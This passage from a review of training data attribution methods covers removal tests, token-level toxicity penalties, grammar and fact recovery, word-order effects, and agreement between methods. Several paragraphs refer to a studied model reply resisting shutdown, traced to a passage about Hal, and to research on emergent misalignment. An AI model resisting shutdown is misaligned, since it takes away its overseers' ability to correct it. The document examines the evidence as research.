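Ruis and colleagues ran such a test on fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Command 2, a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test whose questions often require counting or subtracting numbers in a passage. They estimated how much each example had helped the model with 50 validation questions, removed the most helpful examples, and fine-tuned the original model again on the rest. They repeated the experiment with 10,000 examples from RACE, a multiple-choice reading test.

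For comparison, they removed the same number of examples chosen either at random or by the dot product of gradients, which ignores curvature. The table gives the average accuracy over five training runs.

| Examples removed | Chosen at random | Chosen by plain dot product | Chosen by EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP, 500 | 61% | 55% | 51% |
| DROP, 2,000 | 57% | 43% | 38% |
| RACE, 1,000 | 85% | 84% | 80% |
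| RACE, 2,500 | 81% | 79% | 74% |

The examples with high influence clearly mattered more than random ones. When the team removed 2,000 of them, the model answered about 19 of the 50 DROP questions correctly, compared with 28 or 29 after random removal. Using curvature improved on the plain dot product by only two or three questions, and the plain dot product did slightly better when the team removed 1,000 DROP examples.

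Ruis and colleagues suggest that curvature matters more when training lasts longer, and these models saw each example only once. In another test, they fine-tuned the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 for three passes over a small collection of Wikipedia text and measured its perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. Removing 300 random examples gave a perplexity of 22.15, compared with 22.45 for examples chosen by the plain dot product and 23.05 for those chosen by EK-FAC. By contrast, removing the examples that EK-FAC rated most harmful gave a lower perplexity than removing random ones.

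These results show that the scores, which are designed to estimate effects on log-probability, can also identify data that affects accuracy. But a fine-tuning set of 8,000 examples is very different from a pretraining corpus, where thousands of other documents may teach the same thing. The team also removed examples in groups, while each score estimates the effect of a single example. Ruis and colleagues wanted to run the test on pretraining data, but found that it would take far too much compute for a model of this size.

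### Deleting documents that make a model toxic

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) retrained models from scratch and found that deleting influential documents worked poorly. They wanted to find which training text makes a model produce insults, threats and other toxic language. They first trained Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters, on one billion tokens of web text. They then averaged the gradients of many toxic completions and used EK-FAC to score every training document against this average. Finally, they deleted the highest-scoring documents and trained the model again.

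Deleting up to 10% of the documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Deleting half reduced it by 33%, but also raised perplexity by 21% and lowered accuracy on a separate word-prediction test by 13%.

When the team used Detoxify, a classifier trained to recognize toxic language, to choose which documents to replace with clean text, toxicity fell further than it had after deleting half the corpus by influence, and the model's perplexity didn't get worse. This makes it unlikely that toxicity comes from so many documents that no deletion could do much. The comparison favors the classifier somewhat, because the team also used Detoxify to measure the results. Still, it shows that some of the text responsible was easy to find, and that the influence ranking had not put it at the top.

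Coalson and colleagues identify two problems with the document scores. The first is that a toxic completion is also ordinary English. A document full of common words and punctuation can make it more probable without teaching the model anything toxic. To remove this shared part, they subtracted the average gradient of non-toxic completions from the average gradient of toxic ones:

$$S_t = -(\bar g_{\text{toxic}} - \bar g_{\text{safe}})^\top (G + \lambda I)^{-1}\, \nabla L_t$$

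Here $\nabla L_t$ is the part of a document's gradient that comes from token $t$, so each token gets its own score. This addresses the second problem, that a document's score adds up the effects of all its tokens. Suppose a 500-token page contains a ten-token insult, and each token of the insult scores 0.02 while each of the other 490 scores −0.0005. The page's total is 0.2 − 0.245 = −0.045, so it ranks below a harmless page whose 500 tokens each score 0.0003, for a total of 0.15.

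The team then selected tokens in the top 1% of scores, along with their neighboring tokens, starting with documents that contained many high-scoring tokens and stopping at 2% of the corpus. They changed the training loss so that the model learned to make the selected tokens less probable. They did this instead of deleting the tokens because they expected that, after deletion, the model would still learn from toxic text the selection had missed.

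The next table compares the results for the 160-million-parameter model. The team generated 25 completions for each prompt and counted the prompts that produced at least one toxic completion.

| Treatment of the training data | Prompts with a toxic completion | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 25.84 |
| Replace documents with banned words | 39.0% | 25.63 |
| Replace documents the classifier flags | 30.4% | 25.63 |
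| Penalize tokens with high influence | 5.4% | 26.77 |

The penalty worked far better than any form of deletion, but it differed from deletion in both which text the team selected and what they did with it. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* notes that a classifier that selected single tokens might have done as well with the same penalty, and that a fair comparison would also have to count the compute used to calculate the influence scores. It describes the failed deletion as a mismatch between the size of the text that received a score and the size of the text that mattered.

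The penalty also damaged larger models more. It raised the perplexity of a one-billion-parameter model from 18.74 to 22.22, which the team attributes to the small amount of training data.

These scores carried over between models better than those for the two Command R models, which hardly correlated with each other. Tokens selected with one model also reduced toxicity in models of other sizes, with only small differences. Averaging over many toxic completions probably cancels much of the noise that affects a single query.

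Both main studies scored documents of 512 tokens, so the problem of mixed documents applies to them too. Grosse and colleagues looked at token scores for individual documents but ranked the documents by their total scores.

### Looking for text that researchers had removed

A removal test can show that a group of high-scoring documents mattered without showing what they had in common. Sindlinger and colleagues therefore started with a known property and removed every sentence they could find that had it. They then trained one model on the full text and another on what was left, and kept the test questions that only the first model answered correctly. The removed sentences had evidently supplied something the model needed for these questions, so a good influence score should rank those sentences high.

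The team trained models with the GPT-2 small or medium architecture from scratch on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed text. The grammar tests checked whether a model preferred a correct sentence to an incorrect one that differed by a word or two, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The team sampled 5 million training sentences and scored each by how much more it helped the correct sentence than the incorrect one. They compared plain gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, all with compressed gradients scaled to the same length.

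The table shows the results for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. The last column gives the share of the top ten sentences that had the property, for the best of the three methods.

| Grammatical property | Accuracy, full text | Accuracy, property removed | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | up to 86% |
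| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | up to 30% |

Removal reduced accuracy to roughly chance or below for three of the four properties. The exception was sentences with "there", probably because the filter missed some of them. K-FAC was the best method for all four.

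Many of the other sentences in the top ten were still useful evidence. For "The boy hurt himself", the sentence "The boy hurt his knee" lacks the reflexive but still links "boy" to a masculine pronoun. As the amount of training text increased, the top ten contained fewer sentences with the reflexive itself and more of these related constructions. This agrees with Grosse and colleagues, who found less literal matches for larger models, although here model size and the amount of training text increased together.

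BM25, a simple word-matching method, found sentences with the right property every time for reflexives, where the two test sentences differ only in the reflexive word. It also matched the best influence method for questions with "which". It did worse on the other two properties.

The team also ranked sentences by their influence on the correct sentence alone, without subtracting their influence on an incorrect version, because researchers outside such a test often don't have one. Omitting the subtraction made little difference for "there" and "which", but it was essential for reflexives and for words like "anymore". Both main studies ranked documents by their influence on a single completion, so for some kinds of behavior their rankings could miss the relevant text even if the method otherwise worked well.

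### Facts, and what a theme can hide

The results were weaker for facts. Sindlinger and colleagues used simple relations, such as the one between Warsaw and Poland, and trained another model on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia. They tested only facts whose two names appeared together at least ten times. For each fact the model had learned, they removed the sentences containing both names, and sentences with only one if that name was not too common.

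Filtering lowered accuracy only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The full model got just 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong. A model can often get a fact right by using related text or giving a common answer, so it is hard to say which sentences a good method should find.

Even for those 261 facts, at most 26% of the top ten sentences contained both names. For the model trained on the openly licensed text, the figure was at most 35%. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top sentences named only one of the two, such as a sentence about Paris that doesn't mention France. Some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23." The team thinks these ranked high because scaling all gradients to the same length gives a lot of weight to a single name in a short text. Ruis and colleagues divided by gradient size for a similar reason before reading their top documents, but their documents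 were all 512 tokens long, so no very short text could rank high this way.

Someone reading the top sentences for France's capital would see Paris again and again and conclude that the ranking made sense. They couldn't tell from the list that most of the sentences don't state how Paris is related to France. This mistake is easier to make with the shutdown ranking, because its theme is much vaguer than the name of a city. The passage about Hal could rank high because Hal is a machine that talks, because he wants the crew to stay, or because he uses the words "I enjoy". *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* treats any readable theme as a hypothesis, since the structure, source or vocabulary of the documents could produce the same scores.

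However, a document can matter without having the property that researchers expect. Chang and colleagues found that passages which don't state a fact can still make the model more likely to give it. Similarly, according to Sindlinger and colleagues, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied 15 grammatical phenomena in small models, using filters to find sentences relevant to each one. They removed the most influential sentences that the filters had not matched, then retrained. Accuracy fell more than after removing an equal number of random sentences. So models do learn from some text that looks irrelevant, but it is hard to tell which text that is.

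Sindlinger and colleagues also checked query batching, which both main studies used to score many queries in one pass. Its rankings correlated at only 0.20 to 0.75 with those from two methods that apply K-FAC to compressed gradients. This conflicts with the small errors that the two main studies reported for compressing query gradients. The new check used just 16 pairs of sentences per property, and the methods it compared with are approximations too, so it doesn't show which rankings are wrong. Query batching found at most 6 percentage points fewer sentences with the right property than the best alternative, so the kind of text near the top was again more stable than the exact order.

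### The first president of Astrobia

Researchers can also check what a score responds to by writing the documents themselves. Grosse and colleagues noticed that for "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the top-scoring documents consistently mentioned the office before the name. To test whether the order mattered, they invented a fact that no model could have learned: the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They wrote short training texts and calculated how much each would influence the model's prediction of "Zorald Pfaff" after the rest of the sentence.

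| Change to the training text | Effect on the influence score |
|---|---|
| Reword it, keeping the meaning and the order | Stays high |
| Change the meaning | Falls |
| Leave out the name | Falls to almost zero |
| Put the name before the office | Falls considerably |
| Put the name first and leave out the office | No further change |

In the last row, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia" helped the model no more than a text that gave the name without mentioning the office. Its remaining influence came entirely from making an unusual name more familiar, not from connecting the name with the office. The team found the same pattern with an invented substance, gleem, made of "hydrogenium and oxium".

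The order of the languages also mattered for translation. For a query that translated English into Mandarin, most of the top 100 documents had English text followed by its Mandarin translation. Putting the Mandarin first reduced their influence, by a factor of at least ten according to the paper. The example it prints shows a smaller drop, from 0.116 to 0.030, close to the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

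Grosse and colleagues suggest an explanation based on the network's layers. When the model reads "The first President of Astrobia was", the lower layers process these words and the upper layers predict the name. In the reversed sentence, the lower layers process the name and the upper layers predict the office. Training on the two sentences therefore changes what different layers store about the same words, and a change in the lower layers doesn't directly update the upper ones.

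The test measures influence scores, and the team warns that real training might connect the two orders in ways that influence functions can't capture. Later in 2023, Berglund and colleagues tested real training by fine-tuning models on invented facts in one order and then asking about them in the other. The models did well when a question followed the order of the training text, but when the order was reversed, they gave the correct name no more probability than a random one, a failure the researchers called the "reversal curse".

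Fine-tuning therefore has the same limitation that the scores had suggested. The word-order result is some of the better evidence for influence functions, because training experiments later confirmed an unexpected pattern in the scores. The experiments don't show what happens over a whole pretraining run, where the same fact may appear many times in both orders.

Because of the order effect, a document can contain a fact in full and still score low if it puts the answer first. This may be one reason the answers to factual questions were so often missing from the top 500 documents for Command R. The effect could also favor stories in which a machine learns that someone will switch it off and then objects, since the shutdown dialogue follows the same order.

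### Scores that follow the wrong feature

Standard influence scores measure a training example's effect on the probability of a completion's exact words. *Concept Influence* argues that this draws attention to the wrong features. A harmful answer has a language, a format and a subject as well as a harmful intention, and a training example can raise the answer's probability by matching any of them. The paper cites Li et al. (2024), who found that a large score can accompany a negligible change in the meaning of a model's output.

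*Concept Influence* addresses this by replacing the log-probability of an answer with the strength of an internal direction in the model that represents a trait, such as "evil". The influence score then estimates how a training example would affect that trait. To test this, the team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each made up of half harmless examples and half harmful ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained, and had another model rate how evil the answers were.

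Scores based on the trait did best on all four datasets. Standard influence functions also found examples whose removal made the model less evil, so their scores reflected more than surface features. A much faster method, which only measures how strongly an example activates the trait's direction, was competitive in many settings. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for standard influence functions.

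This doubt is more serious for the shutdown result than for emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning datasets contained only a few kinds of text, half of it harmful by design. A pretraining corpus contains far more text that could match the refusal's wording or tone without involving a machine that wants to survive.

### Other methods and other training runs

If several methods agreed on which documents matter, their results would be easier to trust. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 attribution methods, using seven base models with up to 8 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on five datasets. The methods fall into four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, or shared words.

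Methods from different families agreed weakly. Rankings from gradients and text embeddings were almost uncorrelated. The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher (chance is 50%). Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Across families, it exceeded 65% only when one method used shared words and the other used text embeddings.

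The paper is less clear about how closely methods within the gradient family agree. It describes rankings from plain gradients and from curvature-corrected gradients as more similar than rankings from different families, but elsewhere calls their correlation negligible. The two methods did agree well on which of two documents should rank higher.

The families of methods measure different things, so weak agreement between them doesn't show that influence functions are wrong. For example, a document can closely resemble a completion but teach the model nothing new. Weak agreement does mean researchers can't confirm an influence ranking by showing that a text search finds similar documents, or use one method in place of the other to save money. Schoenegger and Roth studied only models fine-tuned through a small set of added parameters, so agreement could differ for pretraining.

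Training is partly random, which would be a problem even for a perfect method. The random seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its training data, so two runs on the same text produce different models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite *Distributional Training Data Attribution* for evidence that the effect of removing one example depends heavily on this randomness. A document could help one model and do nothing for another, and its score would then apply only to that particular training run.

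To test influence scores, Ruis and colleagues repeated each fine-tuning run five times, and accuracy varied by several percentage points between runs on the same data. Sindlinger and colleagues used only one seed in their test. Neither main study could train a second copy of its large models, so nobody knows whether the passage about Hal would rank first, or even in the top hundred, for another model trained on the same corpus.

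### Findings that depend on single documents and findings that don't

These doubts affect some findings of the two main studies much more than others. They most weaken the claim that a particular document shaped a reply. For the Hal passage, that claim relies on one score for one completion from one training run, with no comparison to a contrasting reply, such as one consenting to shutdown. Almost every problem described above could change this result.

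The correlations between slope problems are much sturdier, because random error in the scores would tend to hide them. If half of the variation in each list of scores were independent noise, a true correlation of 0.64 would appear as

$$0.64 \times \sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} = 0.32,$$

which is the average that Ruis and colleagues found for the smaller model. Noise alone is very unlikely to produce a correlation of that size across 5 million documents. An error that raised the same documents for every query could do so, but it should then appear between factual questions too, where the average was only 0.06.

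The two Command R models also serve as a rough check on the problem of random seeds. In both models, documents' influence scores for different slope problems were correlated, even though the two models' scores for the same documents were almost unrelated.

The argument of *Concept Influence* does apply to these correlations, because slope solutions share a layout and many phrases as well as a calculation.

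The search for answers also compares queries. The same method found answers among the top documents far more often for factual questions than for reasoning problems. A general tendency to miss such documents should affect both. But Sindlinger and colleagues found that the same influence methods recover some kinds of text far more easily than others, so the true gap could be smaller or larger.

The evidence on the role of formulas and code is mixed. The same few documents scored high for many slope problems, which is unlikely to be an accident. Whether they scored high because of the procedure they contain is still partly a matter of interpretation. The toxicity experiment also makes clear that a high score can't prove that removing the code would hurt the model.

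The test with Korean and Turkish translations gives the most reliable finding about self-description, because it doesn't depend on shared words or a reader's judgment. The result could still depend on the random seed, since there was only one model of each size, but the influence grew with each increase in model size.

The evidence against copying is also fairly secure, because Grosse and colleagues relied on keyword search as well as on influence scores.
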